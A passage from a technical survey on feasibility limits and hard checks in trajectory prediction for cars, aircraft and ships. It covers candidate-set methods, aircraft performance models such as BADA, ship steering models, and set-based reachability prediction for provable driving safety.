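*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2021) reports errors that give a realistic value for *r*. On Argoverse 1, a constant-velocity forecast was off by 7.89 meters after 3 seconds, compared with 3.82 meters for the paper's own predictor, PRIME. That makes *r* about 2.1, so the fallback accounts for half the total error once it supplies about a third of the forecasts. In *ReForesight*, where the two errors are closer, the fallback reaches half the total error when it supplies 48% of the forecasts.

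An unmodified filter on Argoverse 2 would exceed the first threshold. About 89% of HPTR's trajectories violate the limits, so even if failures were independent, all six modes would fail in half of all forecasts. A predictor that reproduced the recordings exactly would also fail the test in 27% of cases, and all of its error would come from the fallback.

The formula assumes that cases with rejected forecasts are no harder to predict than the rest. A better test is to compare the errors of the fallback and the rejected forecasts on the same cases. A forecast that zigzags by 10 centimeters fails the acceleration check but may be far more accurate than a constant-velocity forecast for a car that is about to turn. Smoothing such forecasts before filtering would prevent many of them from being rejected.

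A fallback can determine how often rare events such as collisions occur, even if it acts much less often than the learned planner. In SafetyNet's simulations, the fallback layer kept collisions close to zero even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. SafetyNet's low collision rate therefore depended almost entirely on the fallback layer, although the fully trained version used it only 7.9% of the time on the road.

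### Checking candidates in advance

A filter can also run before the network predicts. The system prepares a set of candidate trajectories, removes the infeasible ones, and has the network assign probabilities to the rest. This prevents infeasible predictions, but the network cannot predict a path that is missing from the set.

*CoverNet* (Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues, 2019) builds its fixed set from 20,000 recorded trajectories. An algorithm repeatedly picks the trajectory that stays within a given tolerance of the most others at every step. These trajectories come from real vehicles, but a stationary car cannot follow one that starts at 15 m/s.

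The dynamic set avoids this problem by running a bicycle model from the car's current state with different combinations of constant acceleration and sideways acceleration. A hybrid set adds recorded trajectories that the dynamic set does not cover, so the feasibility guarantee does not apply to the added trajectories. The table shows results for 6-second forecasts on nuScenes.

| Set | Tolerance (m) | Trajectories | Average error of the most probable (m) | One of the top five always within 2 m |
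|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 | 64 | 5.16 | 8% |
| Fixed | 4 | 415 | 5.07 | 17% |
| Fixed | 2 | 2,206 | 5.41 | 24% |
| Dynamic | 3 | 357 | 3.90 | 33% |
| Hybrid | about 2 | 774 | 3.87 | 33% |

Halving the tolerance of the fixed set takes five to six times as many trajectories. If that continued, a tolerance of half a meter would require about 60,000. A finer set is also harder to choose from, and the most probable trajectory had the highest error with the largest set. Phan-Minh and colleagues suspect that nuScenes is too small to train a model to choose among so many trajectories, because results on their own much larger dataset kept improving as the trajectory set grew.

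PRIME generates candidate trajectories for each car separately. It searches the map for paths the car could take, about three on average, and combines 35 final speeds with 9 sideways positions on each. Smooth polynomial curves connect the current state to these end states. A hard filter then removes every candidate that exceeds a speed of 33 m/s, an acceleration of 8 m/s² or a curvature of 0.33 per meter. On average 484 remain, about half of those generated, and a network selects six.

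| Argoverse 1, best of six | PRIME | LaneGCN (unconstrained) |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (m) | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Final error (m) | 1.56 | 1.36 |
| Forecasts that miss the endpoint by over 2 m | 11.5% | 16.3% |
| Trajectories over the curvature limit | 0% | 16.5% |

PRIME misses the endpoint less often, but its average error is 40% higher. One possible reason is that every candidate starts with zero acceleration, even if the car is already braking.

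Song and colleagues traced many of PRIME's failures to noisy tracks. If the estimated heading or speed is wrong, all the candidates may be far from the actual path, and the network cannot correct this because it only chooses among them. Generating one candidate takes 0.1 to 0.2 milliseconds on a single processor thread, so a full set for one car takes 0.1 to 0.2 seconds unless candidates are generated in parallel.

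*KI-PMF* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm et al., 2023) starts with a fixed set of 2,800 trajectories that meet kinematic constraints and removes those that leave the road. The check takes less than half a millisecond per scene and discards nearly 48% of the set. According to the paper, 99% of the predictions then stay within the drivable area. The filter as published checks only the road layout, not whether the car can follow the trajectory at its current speed.

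Restricting the network to a set of trajectories reduces resolution. Even if it always picked the closest trajectory in the set, its average error would be 0.92 meters, compared with 0.90 for LaneGCN, which doesn't use a set. The actual error was 1.76 meters. A differently constructed set lowered the minimum possible error to 0.79 meters and the actual error to 1.12. Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the sparse set and propose switching between several sets while driving.

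### Learned scores and hard checks

Many newer systems rank or select candidate trajectories with a network that estimates whether each one is acceptable. These estimates can be wrong, especially in scenes unlike the training data. A hard check instead calculates a quantity such as curvature from the trajectory and compares it with a limit, so it can guarantee that every accepted trajectory meets that limit.

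*LAMP* trains a selector to choose 16 of 64 typical motions, favoring those that end near a lane the car can legally reach. A second network turns the chosen motions into forecasts. This raised the share of forecasts that fit the lane layout and traffic rules from 66.5% for MTR, the predictor on which *LAMP* builds, to 77.4%. The average error of the best of six forecasts rose from 0.84 to 0.90 meters.

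The remaining 22.6% of forecasts were not acceptable, so this selection is not a guarantee. The training target depends only on where a motion ends, and the second network can still change the path after the selection. Stricter selection, with 6 motions instead of 16, lowered the share of acceptable forecasts to 75.8% and raised the average error to 1.07 meters.

In *Driving on Registers*, Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) apply learned scores to plans for the ego vehicle. Their planner, DrivoR, generates candidates from camera images, and a separate network estimates six scores for each, on criteria such as collisions, the drivable area, progress and comfort. During training, the correct scores come from an oracle that has access to the true positions of other vehicles and the road. The oracle isn't available during driving, so DrivoR combines the estimates and picks the candidate with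 the highest total. Developers can change the weight of each score without retraining, for example to favor comfort over speed.

On the NAVSIM benchmark, 98.3% to 99.2% of DrivoR's plans stayed within the drivable area, depending on the training data. Kirby and colleagues describe no separate check that would catch the plans that left it.

Learned scores can also favor the wrong kind of plan. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested versions of DrivoR without cameras, and their scores often selected a trajectory in which the car never moved. Changing the weights raised one version's driving score from 0.5 to 11.6 and another's from 26.6 to 34.7. A hard check on vehicle limits would not have prevented this, because standing still breaks none of them. *FeasibleFlow* warns that a learned ranking can make the opposite error and favor candidates that make fast progress, and notes that no ranking can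 improve the candidates themselves.

A camera-based planner has to estimate where the road ends and where other cars will go, so it needs some learned judgment for both. But acceleration and curvature can be computed directly from the planned trajectory, so a developer can test them exactly, reject the candidates that fail, and use the learned score to choose among the rest.

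## Aircraft and ships

Predictors for aircraft and ships can use the same penalties, motion models and filters as predictors for cars, but the limits are harder to specify. An airliner's limits change with its weight and altitude, a large ship takes tens of seconds to respond to its rudder, and both drift with wind or currents. Position reports also arrive seconds or minutes apart. Few studies count how many forecasts are physically impossible.

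### An aircraft as a moving point

Air traffic software usually treats an aircraft as a single point on which thrust, drag, lift and weight act. Sun, Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2020), in *OpenAP*, give these equations for still air:

$$\dot x = V\sin\psi\cos\gamma,\qquad \dot y = V\cos\psi\cos\gamma,\qquad \dot h = V\sin\gamma$$

$$\dot\psi = \frac{g\tan\phi}{V\cos\gamma},\qquad \dot V = \frac{T-D}{m} - g\sin\gamma$$

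The position is *x* to the east, *y* to the north and *h* upward. *V* is the airspeed, ψ the heading, γ the climb angle and φ the bank angle, which is how far the wings tilt in a turn. *T* is thrust, *D* drag and *m* mass. A sixth equation updates the mass as the engines burn fuel.

In level flight, the turning radius is

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi}$$

At 230 m/s and 25 degrees of bank, an aircraft's turning radius is about 11.6 kilometers. The aircraft turns 1.1 degrees per second and takes 79 seconds to turn 90 degrees. At an approach speed of 70 m/s, the same bank gives a radius of 1.1 kilometers. A bank limit therefore caps sideways acceleration instead of curvature, like the friction limit for cars. The equations still allow the bank angle to jump from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right in one step, which takes a real airliner several seconds.

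Climbing and accelerating draw on the same surplus of thrust over drag. Rearranging the last equation gives the climb rate:

$$\dot h = V\left(\frac{T-D}{mg} - \frac{\dot V}{g}\right)$$

Suppose the surplus thrust is 5% of the aircraft's weight and the airspeed is 200 m/s. The aircraft can climb at 10 m/s (about 2,000 feet per minute) at constant speed or accelerate at 0.49 m/s² in level flight, but it cannot do both at once. Separate limits on climb and acceleration would allow both at once, just as separate limits on braking and cornering would allow a car to do both at full strength.

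### Limits that change during the flight

The most widely used source of limits is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. Nuic (2010), in *User Manual for the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA) Revision 3.8*, lists these values for civil flights:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Bank angle in takeoff and landing | 25° |
| Bank angle in a holding pattern | 35° |
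| Bank angle otherwise | 45° |
| Acceleration along the path | 0.61 m/s² |
| Acceleration at right angles to the path, in climb or descent | 1.5 m/s² |
| Minimum speed | 1.3 times the stall speed (1.2 in takeoff) |
| Maximum speed | Set for each aircraft type |
| Maximum altitude | Depends on type, weight and temperature |

The stall speed is the lowest speed at which the wings can carry the aircraft. It grows with the square root of the weight, so a 20% increase in weight raises it by about 10%. It also depends on flap position.

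Some limits also depend on one another. Above 15,000 feet, a jet must stay fast enough to avoid buffeting, which is shaking caused by disturbed airflow over the wings. BADA's formula for this minimum speed leaves a margin of 0.2 g, enough for the wings to carry 1.2 times the aircraft's weight. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings have to carry 1/cos φ times the weight, so the margin allows a bank of 34 degrees. A test that checks speed and bank separately would accept a jet in a level turn at this minimum speed with the 45-degree bank in the table, although the jet could not hold that turn without buffeting.

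BADA's acceleration limit of 0.61 m/s² is a setting for simulating ordinary flights. At that rate, an airliner would need 4.6 kilometers of runway to reach a takeoff speed of 75 m/s, which is longer than most runways. *FLY-EVAL++* (2026), a test for flight predictions made by language models, classifies an acceleration as implausible only above 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²), eight times BADA's limit.

### Wind

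The equations above describe motion through the air, but surveillance systems track motion over the ground. An airliner flying at 230 m/s with a 50 m/s tailwind has a ground speed of 280 m/s. If software treats ground speed as airspeed, the aircraft may appear to exceed its maximum speed. In a headwind, it can appear to fly too slowly to stay up.

A less obvious error is that a filter applying BADA's limit of 0.61 m/s² to ground speeds would reject an ordinary turn. If the aircraft turns from the tailwind into a headwind, its ground speed drops from 280 to 180 m/s while its airspeed stays constant. At 25 degrees of bank, the ground speed changes at up to 1.0 m/s², which exceeds the limit.

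The remedy is to subtract the wind before testing. Researchers can estimate the wind from weather forecasts or, as Sun and colleagues note, from data that aircraft transmit. Any error in the wind estimate carries over to the computed airspeed.

### What performance models supply

BADA provides coefficients for each aircraft type, which software uses to calculate thrust, drag, fuel use and the limits on speed and altitude. Users need a license. Revision 3.16 has coefficients for 264 types, according to the documentation of pycontrails, a software library that can read BADA's files.

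Rarer aircraft types use the coefficients of another type. In a sample file from 2002 in Nuic's manual, the Antonov An-124 cargo aircraft uses those of the Boeing 737-200, although the Antonov is roughly seven times as heavy. EUROCONTROL has since revised these assignments, but a developer should still check which types have their own data. *Extending Aircraft Coverage of the Poll Schumann Model Using Public Data* (2026) instead reconstructs the missing parameters of another performance model from public technical sources, so the result depends on the quality of those sources.

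OpenAP is a free alternative. Its motion data come from recorded flights, which Sun and colleagues divide into seven phases, from takeoff to landing. For quantities such as climb rate and speed, OpenAP gives a typical value, a minimum, a maximum and a probability distribution. These ranges describe how airlines normally fly, so they are useful for finding unusual forecasts, but an emergency descent could fall outside them and still be physically possible.

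Neither model contains the weight of a particular flight, which airlines seldom publish. This matters because two aircraft of the same type can climb very differently. The time to reach 30,000 feet had a standard deviation of 55.5 seconds across 50 recorded climbs of the Boeing 737-800, while BADA's standard climb lasts 499 seconds. Hodgkin, Pepper and Thomas (2026) use this comparison in *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* to argue for learning part of the model from data.

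### A learned climb inside BADA

Their predictor for climbing aircraft combines a built-in motion model with a rejection filter:

1. It represents thrust and airspeed as curves over altitude. Each curve is an average plus a weighted sum of standard shapes found in past flights.
2. A learned model predicts a probability distribution for the weights from 14 inputs, including wind, temperature, airline and departure airport.
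3. The program draws a set of weights, builds the two curves and uses BADA's energy equation to calculate the climb.
4. The filter discards the trajectory if the climb rate falls below 500 feet per minute at any radar update.

Hodgkin and colleagues compared two learned models with a baseline that draws weights without using the inputs. Their data are nearly 80,000 radar tracks of ten aircraft types climbing above 15,000 feet over the United Kingdom, from 60 days in 2019 and 2020. Each prediction covers the whole climb.

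| Model | Trajectories rejected | Improvement over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.8% | |
| Gaussian process | 2.8% | 22.5% |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 3.2% | 20% |

The improvement is an average over six accuracy scores for climb time, climb rate and airspeed. The paper does not give errors in seconds or meters. Filtering requires few extra draws here, since even the baseline needs only 1.07 draws per accepted trajectory.

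The rejection rate measures violations of the UK's legal minimum climb rate of 500 feet per minute. Slower climbs can be physically possible. BADA defines the maximum altitude of a fully loaded aircraft as the height at which it can still climb at about 300 feet per minute, so the filter would discard a feasible climb near that height. Hodgkin and colleagues also removed radar points with climb rates below 500 feet per minute from the training data.

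The paper says that BADA ensures physical constraints such as a steadily increasing altitude during a climb, but the energy equation alone can't guarantee this. If the sampled thrust is lower than the drag, the calculated trajectory descends, and only the filter removes it. The distributions also have no upper bound, and the paper describes no check against the engines' maximum thrust, so an impossibly fast climb could pass. Clipping the thrust to BADA's maximum would prevent this, much as a kinematic layer clips a car's acceleration.

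### Aircraft predictors without limits

Other recent aircraft predictors learn motion without explicit limits. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model on 12 days of flights around San Francisco, using data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position and velocity. The model forecasts about 128 seconds ahead and can generate many different trajectories for one aircraft.

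A single draw from a network with 7.1 million parameters had an average horizontal error of 996 meters, compared with 1,344 meters for a constant-velocity forecast. For the best of 20 draws, the horizontal error was 306 meters on average and 569 meters at the end of the forecast. The evaluation uses displacement errors and the probability assigned to the true position, neither of which tests whether predictions stay within limits on bank angle, climb rate or speed. The network outputs positions and velocities separately, and no equation forces them to agree.

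A physics-based model does not necessarily include physical limits. *A Neural ODE Approach to Aircraft Flight Dynamics Modelling* (2025) trains a model on flight-recorder data to predict the rates of change of an Airbus A320's motion, and lists limited physical constraints among the model's shortcomings.

*Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE* (2025) tests its model by converting each generated trajectory into waypoints, flying them in the BlueSky air traffic simulator, and measuring the distance between the generated and simulated paths. The distance gives a graded score rather than a pass or fail. A small distance shows that the simulated aircraft can follow the path, but the result depends on the simulator's performance model and control software.

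### How a ship turns

When a ship's rudder moves, the hull begins to turn slowly and takes time to reach a steady rate. The Nomoto model describes this with two coefficients:

$$T\dot r + r = K\delta$$

Here *r* is the turn rate, δ the rudder angle, *K* the turn rate per degree of rudder, and *T* a time constant (no longer thrust). If the rudder moves to a fixed angle at time zero, the turn rate is

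$$r(t) = K\delta\left(1-e^{-t/T}\right)$$

For example, a cargo ship with *K* at 0.03 per second, *T* at 30 seconds and the rudder at 35 degrees has a steady turn rate of 1.05 degrees per second.

| Time after the rudder moves | Turn rate (degrees per second) | Change in heading | Change without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.30 | 1.6° | 10.5° |
| 30 s | 0.66 | 11.6° | 31.5° |
| 60 s | 0.91 | 35.8° | 63.0° |

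A limit on curvature alone would allow a forecast in which the ship reaches its full turn rate instantly. That forecast would be 20 degrees off within half a minute.

*Multimodal Trajectory Planning for Surface Vehicles using Turning Circle-based Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this model to plan a ship's path and calculates the minimum turning radius as the speed divided by the steady turn rate at full rudder. At 7 m/s, the example ship's minimum turning radius is about 380 meters. The planner omits sideways slip and speed loss in turns, and relies on safety margins to cover them.

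With a fixed *K*, this formula halves the turning radius when the ship halves its speed. Real ships turn in roughly the same circle at any moderate speed, because the rudder produces less force when water flows past it more slowly. A developer should therefore adjust *K* for speed, or a ship at half speed could appear to turn twice as tightly as it can.

*JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for training navigation software on recorded ship tracks, uses a discrete version of the delay:

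$$\Delta\psi_k = \alpha\,\Delta\psi_{k-1} + (1-\alpha)\,a_k$$

The change in heading at each step, Δψ, is a blend of the previous change and the new command *a*, weighted by α. A higher α makes the ship respond more slowly. Solving the equation for *a* gives the command behind each recorded movement, so the simulator can reproduce every recording exactly.

If commands have no limit, some command can reproduce any movement, so an exact match does not show that a track is feasible. Inverting the delay also amplifies noise. With α at 0.9, an error of 1 degree in a single heading change produces a command of 10 degrees, followed by one of −9 degrees at the next step. A feasibility test therefore needs to smooth the track before calculating the commands, and to set a limit on them.

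### Drift from current and wind

A ship also moves with the water around it, and wind pushes its hull sideways. If a ship points north and moves through the water at 5 m/s while a current carries it east at 1.5 m/s, its path over the ground is 17 degrees off its heading. This motion is normal for a ship, but it would fail the 1 m/s limit on sideways speed that Girase and colleagues use for cars. A ship heading directly into the same current at 1 m/s through the water would move backward over the ground.

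*JaxNaviSim* keeps the drift separate from the ship's motion through the water, so the steering model applies only to the motion the crew controls. A predictor could do the same by forecasting the ship's motion through the water and adding an estimate of the current. Without such an estimate, limits on speed over the ground have to be loose enough to allow for the drift.

### Faulty and missing position reports

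Most ship predictors learn from Automatic Identification System (AIS) reports, in which ships broadcast their identity, position, speed and course. The reports are irregular and sometimes wrong. If a ship travels at 7 m/s and reports every 10 seconds, a single timestamp that is 5 seconds late makes its speed appear to fall to 4.7 m/s and then rise to 14 m/s. Two ships that broadcast the same identity number can look like one ship jumping between two places.

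Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, examined a month of AIS data from Denmark and another from the US Gulf Coast. The median time between reports was 10 seconds in the Danish data and 70 seconds in the American. They split tracks at gaps of more than 30 minutes and removed the position jitter of ships at berth, which dominates the raw data. After cleaning, 28% of the Danish reports and 3% of the American ones remained.

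Many ship predictors then convert the tracks to a regular time grid, which limits what a feasibility test can detect. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had use one point every 10 minutes, and the cargo ship in the example could complete a full circle in that time. A test on such a track can detect an impossible speed but hardly ever an impossible turn.

Rounding positions causes a similar problem. TrAISformer, a widely used ship predictor, chooses among grid cells 1.1 kilometers long from north to south. Moving a position by one cell in that direction changes the implied speed over 10 minutes by 1.9 m/s. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had found that forecasts made by choosing the most probable cell at each step were as kinematically consistent as recordings rounded to the same grid. This is a weak test because the rounding makes the recordings inconsistent too.

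In tests on waters missing from the training data, models that use absolute positions had errors five to eight times as large as a constant-velocity forecast's. A version of TrAISformer that uses positions relative to the ship had at most 1.2 times that forecast's error. A filter that replaces an absolute-position forecast with a constant-velocity one would therefore usually improve accuracy in unfamiliar waters, unlike in the car examples discussed earlier.

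### A penalty for ship predictions

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Alam, Soares and colleagues, 2025) adds a physics penalty to several kinds of neural network. At each 2-minute step, the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted displacement and one calculated from the ship's last observed speed, course, acceleration and turn rate.

This penalty does not enforce a limit. The basic version keeps all four observed values fixed over the entire horizon, so it favors nearly the same displacement at every step, which amounts to a straight line at constant speed. It penalizes a forecast of an ordinary turn, but not a forecast that a ship will continue at an impossible speed if the ship's last report contained that speed.

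The networks received 30 minutes of AIS data and predicted the next 30. The table shows average displacement errors for tankers.

| Waters | Network | Without penalty (m) | With penalty (m) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | Convolutional (larger TCN) | 2,652 | 1,800 | −32% |
| Arctic | Convolutional and recurrent (smaller ConvLSTM) | 1,613 | 1,384 | −14% |
| Strait of Georgia | Transformer | 605 | 554 | −8% |
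| Strait of Georgia | Convolutional and recurrent (larger ConvLSTM) | 637 | 654 | +3% |

The largest improvements are in the Arctic, where recordings were few and ships mostly sail straight across open water. Both conditions favor a penalty that pulls forecasts toward a straight line. The Arctic test is also small and includes about 22 of the 216 tanker tracks.

Alam and colleagues say that the method maintains physical consistency, but they did not measure violations. The closest evidence is a plotted example in which the unpenalized forecast has many spikes.

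### More time to compute

A self-driving car may need new forecasts for dozens of road users every tenth of a second. Aircraft in the data used by Petit and colleagues report about every 3 seconds, which allows 30 times as long to compute new forecasts. Ships report less often, allowing 100 times as long in the Danish data and 700 times as long in the American data.

Methods that are too slow for a car can therefore be practical for aircraft. The 7.1-million-parameter version of *FlowATC* takes 67 milliseconds to draw 20 trajectories for one aircraft on a workstation graphics card. It could process about 45 aircraft one after another between two reports, but only one road user in a tenth of a second. PRIME's candidate search for cars takes up to 0.2 seconds per vehicle, which would also fit easily between two reports from a single aircraft.

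*FlowATC* would take 67 seconds to process 1,000 aircraft one by one, so a control center tracking that many would have to use batches or several processors. The extra time is most useful for correcting individual trajectories, for example by running a projection until it converges instead of stopping after a fixed number of steps.

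## What a feasibility guarantee does and does not protect against

A hard limit keeps impossible motion out of a forecast, but the forecast can still be wrong about where other vehicles will be. A limit that is too tight can also rule out positions the vehicles could reach, which a planner needs to know about. Proving that a plan avoids collisions takes a different kind of prediction that covers every motion the other vehicles could make.

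### What the guarantee depends on

A claim that a forecast is "guaranteed feasible" is incomplete unless it specifies the motion model, the limits, the starting state and the numerical method. Yu and colleagues state such conditions for their corrector, whose output is consistent only with its learned model and the previous state it receives.

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s and a predictor forecasts that the car will brake at its limit of 8 m/s². The stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 25 meters. The table changes one condition at a time.

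| Condition | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 25 m |
| Steps of 0.1 s, each at the speed from the start of the step | 26 m |
| Steps of 0.1 s, each at the speed from the end of the step | 24 m |
| True speed of 22 m/s, tracked as 20 m/s | 30 m |
| Icy road with a friction coefficient of 0.1 | 204 m |

The forecast satisfies the limit in every row. The bicycle model does not include the road surface, so a forecast of hard braking on ice counts as feasible even though no tire could produce it. The numerical method matters less, but it differs between published systems. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed from the end of each step, while the layer by Cui and colleagues uses the speed from the start. A solver's tolerance is usually harmless, since exceeding the limit by 0.01 m/s² shortens the stop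 by only 3 centimeters.

### Feasible but wrong

A constant-velocity forecast never breaks a limit on acceleration or curvature, but it can still be wrong. If the car in the example brakes, the forecast puts it 60 meters ahead after 3 seconds, when it has actually stopped at 25 meters.

Baden and colleagues argue that a kinematic layer makes predictions more trustworthy and helps the network generalize. The U-turns described earlier are a counterexample to the claim about generalization, because even the best forecasts with a unicycle layer were less accurate than those without it. Vehicle limits also do not keep a forecast on the road. In the tests on altered roads, that required a separate boundary constraint.

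*Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2024) tests several planners among simulated pedestrians and measures how much wrong forecasts contribute to collisions. Every planner collided at least once. In a second run, the planners predicted the pedestrians' motion with the same model that the simulator used to move them. Collisions for the paper's own planner, T-MPC++, fell almost to zero, so wrong forecasts had caused most of its earlier collisions.

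### A hard stop beyond the limit

Feasibility limits can also introduce errors. Suppose the ego vehicle follows the car in the example at the same speed. To stop behind it without touching it, the ego vehicle needs a gap of

$$d = v_e T + \frac{v_e^2}{2a_e} - \frac{v_l^2}{2a_l}$$

Here *T* is the ego vehicle's reaction time, *v* is speed, *a* is braking deceleration, and the subscripts refer to the ego vehicle and the leading car. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses this formula and a second one for cases where the gap is smallest while both vehicles are still moving.

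With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 8 m/s², the ego vehicle travels 45 meters before it stops.

| Braking of the car ahead | It stops in | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (the predictor's limit) | 25 m | 20 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 25 m |
| 12 m/s² | 16.7 m | 28.3 m |

If the planner relies on the limit and keeps a 20-meter gap, but the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 meters too short. The ego vehicle hits the stopped car at 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h. New forecasts during the stop do not help, because the ego vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. If it could also brake at 10 m/s², it would stop just in time.

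Every hard constraint discussed so far has this problem. Even projection, which preserves the predicted stop, would place it at least 5 meters too far ahead.

In real traffic, some kinds of road user break such limits more often than others. Koschi and Althoff checked their default assumptions by driving a test car four times along a 17-kilometer route near Munich and recording how often other road users broke them.

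| Assumption | Share of cases that broke it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles drive at up to 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicles do not reverse | 2.01% |
| Cyclists accelerate or brake at up to 3.5 m/s² | 0.59% |
| Pedestrians accelerate or slow down at up to 1 m/s² | 6.91% |
| Pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s | 5.83% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to measurement errors or an incomplete map. Their total of 90,779 motor vehicles evidently counts each vehicle once per planning cycle. The low violation rate for motor vehicles is weak evidence that the 8 m/s² limit is high enough, since four afternoon drives contain few emergency stops. The pedestrian limits are too tight for anyone who runs.

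### Skids, collisions and towed cars

A skidding car can move in a different direction from the one it faces, which violates the bicycle model's no-slip assumption. Suppose a car slides north at 15 m/s with its hood pointing east. A bicycle or unicycle layer moves the car roughly in the direction it faces, so the forecast starts out heading east. At constant speed, the tightest turn back to the north within the friction limit for dry asphalt has a radius of 23 meters, which puts the forecast 23 meters to the side of the car's real path. A double integrator can represent the slide correctly.

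Collisions break the acceleration limits. If a car at 50 km/h hits a stationary car of equal weight from behind and the two stay together, the struck car reaches about 7 m/s within roughly a tenth of a second, an acceleration of about 70 m/s². A layer that limits acceleration to 8 m/s² would cap the struck car's predicted speed at 0.8 m/s in that time, so the model could not predict that the impact pushes the car into the ego vehicle's lane.

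When a tow truck pulls a car backward, the car's tracked heading points opposite to its motion. The wheels on the ground may roll normally, but a predictor with a minimum speed of zero cannot represent backward motion. If the tracker reverses the heading to match the motion, the forecast rotates the car about the wrong axle.

### Setting the limits wide

A developer can avoid the braking problem by setting wider limits. Girase and colleagues allow braking at 12 m/s², which covers the hard stop in the example. Althoff and Magdici's *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* uses 10 m/s², which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 1.02.

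Wider limits do not help with the other cases. The bicycle model's equations exclude sideways sliding whatever the steering limit is. Allowing the struck car's acceleration would require a limit of 70 m/s², but the zigzag forecast from the beginning, which implies 40 m/s², would then also pass, and the limit would exclude very little.

A network may also fail to predict a motion that its output layer permits. One trained on ordinary traffic, for example, will seldom forecast braking at 10 m/s², so the planner would still keep too small a gap. The planner has to account for the hardest possible stop, whatever probability the network assigns to it.

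### Predicting every possible motion

Set-based prediction does this by calculating the whole region that another road user could occupy. It starts from a set of states $\mathcal S_0$, which covers the measurement error, and applies every control in the permitted set $\mathcal U$:

$$\mathcal R(t) = \{\chi(t;\,s_0,u) \mid s_0 \in \mathcal S_0,\ u(\tau)\in\mathcal U \text{ for all } \tau \le t\}$$

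Here χ is the state that the vehicle reaches at time *t* from the starting state $s_0$ under the controls *u*, and $\mathcal R(t)$ is the reachable set.

In the simplest model, the vehicle can accelerate in any direction up to a limit *a*. If its starting state is known exactly, its center after *t* seconds lies in a disc of radius $\tfrac12 at^2$ around the point it would reach at constant velocity. The table applies this to the car at 20 m/s with a limit of 8 m/s².

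| Time | Center of the disc | Radius | Nearest point | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 4 m | 16 m | 24 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 16 m | 24 m | 56 m |
| 2.5 s | 50 m | 25 m | 25 m | 75 m |
| 3 s | 60 m | 36 m | 24 m | 96 m |

The nearest point at 2.5 seconds is the emergency stop from the earlier example. At 3 seconds the disc includes positions where the car has stopped and begun to reverse. Koschi and Althoff exclude reversing unless they observe a vehicle doing it.

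The predicted region can be made smaller by calculating several regions from different simplified models and keeping only their overlap. One model limits acceleration in every direction. Another assumes that the car follows the lanes and limits its speed and engine power. Others remove areas that the car could reach only by turning too tightly, ignoring a right of way or merging too close to the ego vehicle. A vehicle that meets all the assumptions lies inside every region, so it also lies inside their overlap.

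### Why the sets support a proof

Each region is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every position the other vehicle can reach under the assumptions and possibly some it cannot. If the ego vehicle's path never touches the region, it also avoids every reachable position. Althoff and Magdici use over-approximations because computing the exact region is provably impossible.

Errors that enlarge the region waste space but leave the proof valid. If a developer forgets a traffic rule, for example, the region also includes some unlawful motion. With a single forecast, no direction of error is always safe. Predicting harder braking than actually occurs protects a vehicle following behind, but it can make crossing in front look safe when it is not.

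Generating many feasible trajectories does not prove safety either, because there are infinitely many possible motions and a finite sample can miss one that leads to a collision. Probability distributions have a similar weakness, since a calculated collision probability of zero does not rule out a collision.

The check also has to cover the time between steps. Two cars crossing at 15 m/s each move 7.5 meters in half a second, so they could pass through each other between two checks without overlapping at either. Althoff and Magdici therefore calculate the region for whole time intervals, and split an interval into shorter ones if it contains a possible conflict.

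Their planner uses the regions as follows:

1. It makes a plan for several seconds ahead from forecasts of likely behavior.
2. It takes the first part of this plan and adds a fail-safe maneuver, such as braking to a standstill.
3. It checks both parts against the predicted regions.
4. If they do not overlap, the vehicle adopts the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe maneuver.

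The vehicle therefore always has a checked plan that ends in a safe state. A learned predictor can supply the forecasts in the first step, and its mistakes then affect progress and comfort but don't invalidate the proof. In a simulated example, the long plan covered 5 seconds and the set-based prediction covered half a second. A neighboring car swerved toward the ego vehicle twice. The original plan remained safe the first time, but the second time the ego vehicle carried out its fail-safe maneuver.

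### What the proof assumes

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property legal safety, meaning that the autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Koschi and Althoff point out that absolute safety is impossible because another driver can always run into the vehicle from behind. The guarantee in *SanDRA* (2025), which uses set-based prediction to check decisions by a large language model, likewise covers only behavior consistent with the assumed traffic rules and motion models.

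If a road user breaks an assumption, the software can drop or loosen that assumption. *SPOT*, CommonRoad's tool for set-based prediction, does this separately for each road user. Dropping or loosening an assumption enlarges the predicted region and leaves the ego vehicle less room. When a road user exceeds the acceleration limit, Koschi and Althoff raise the limit to the measured value plus 0.5 m/s².

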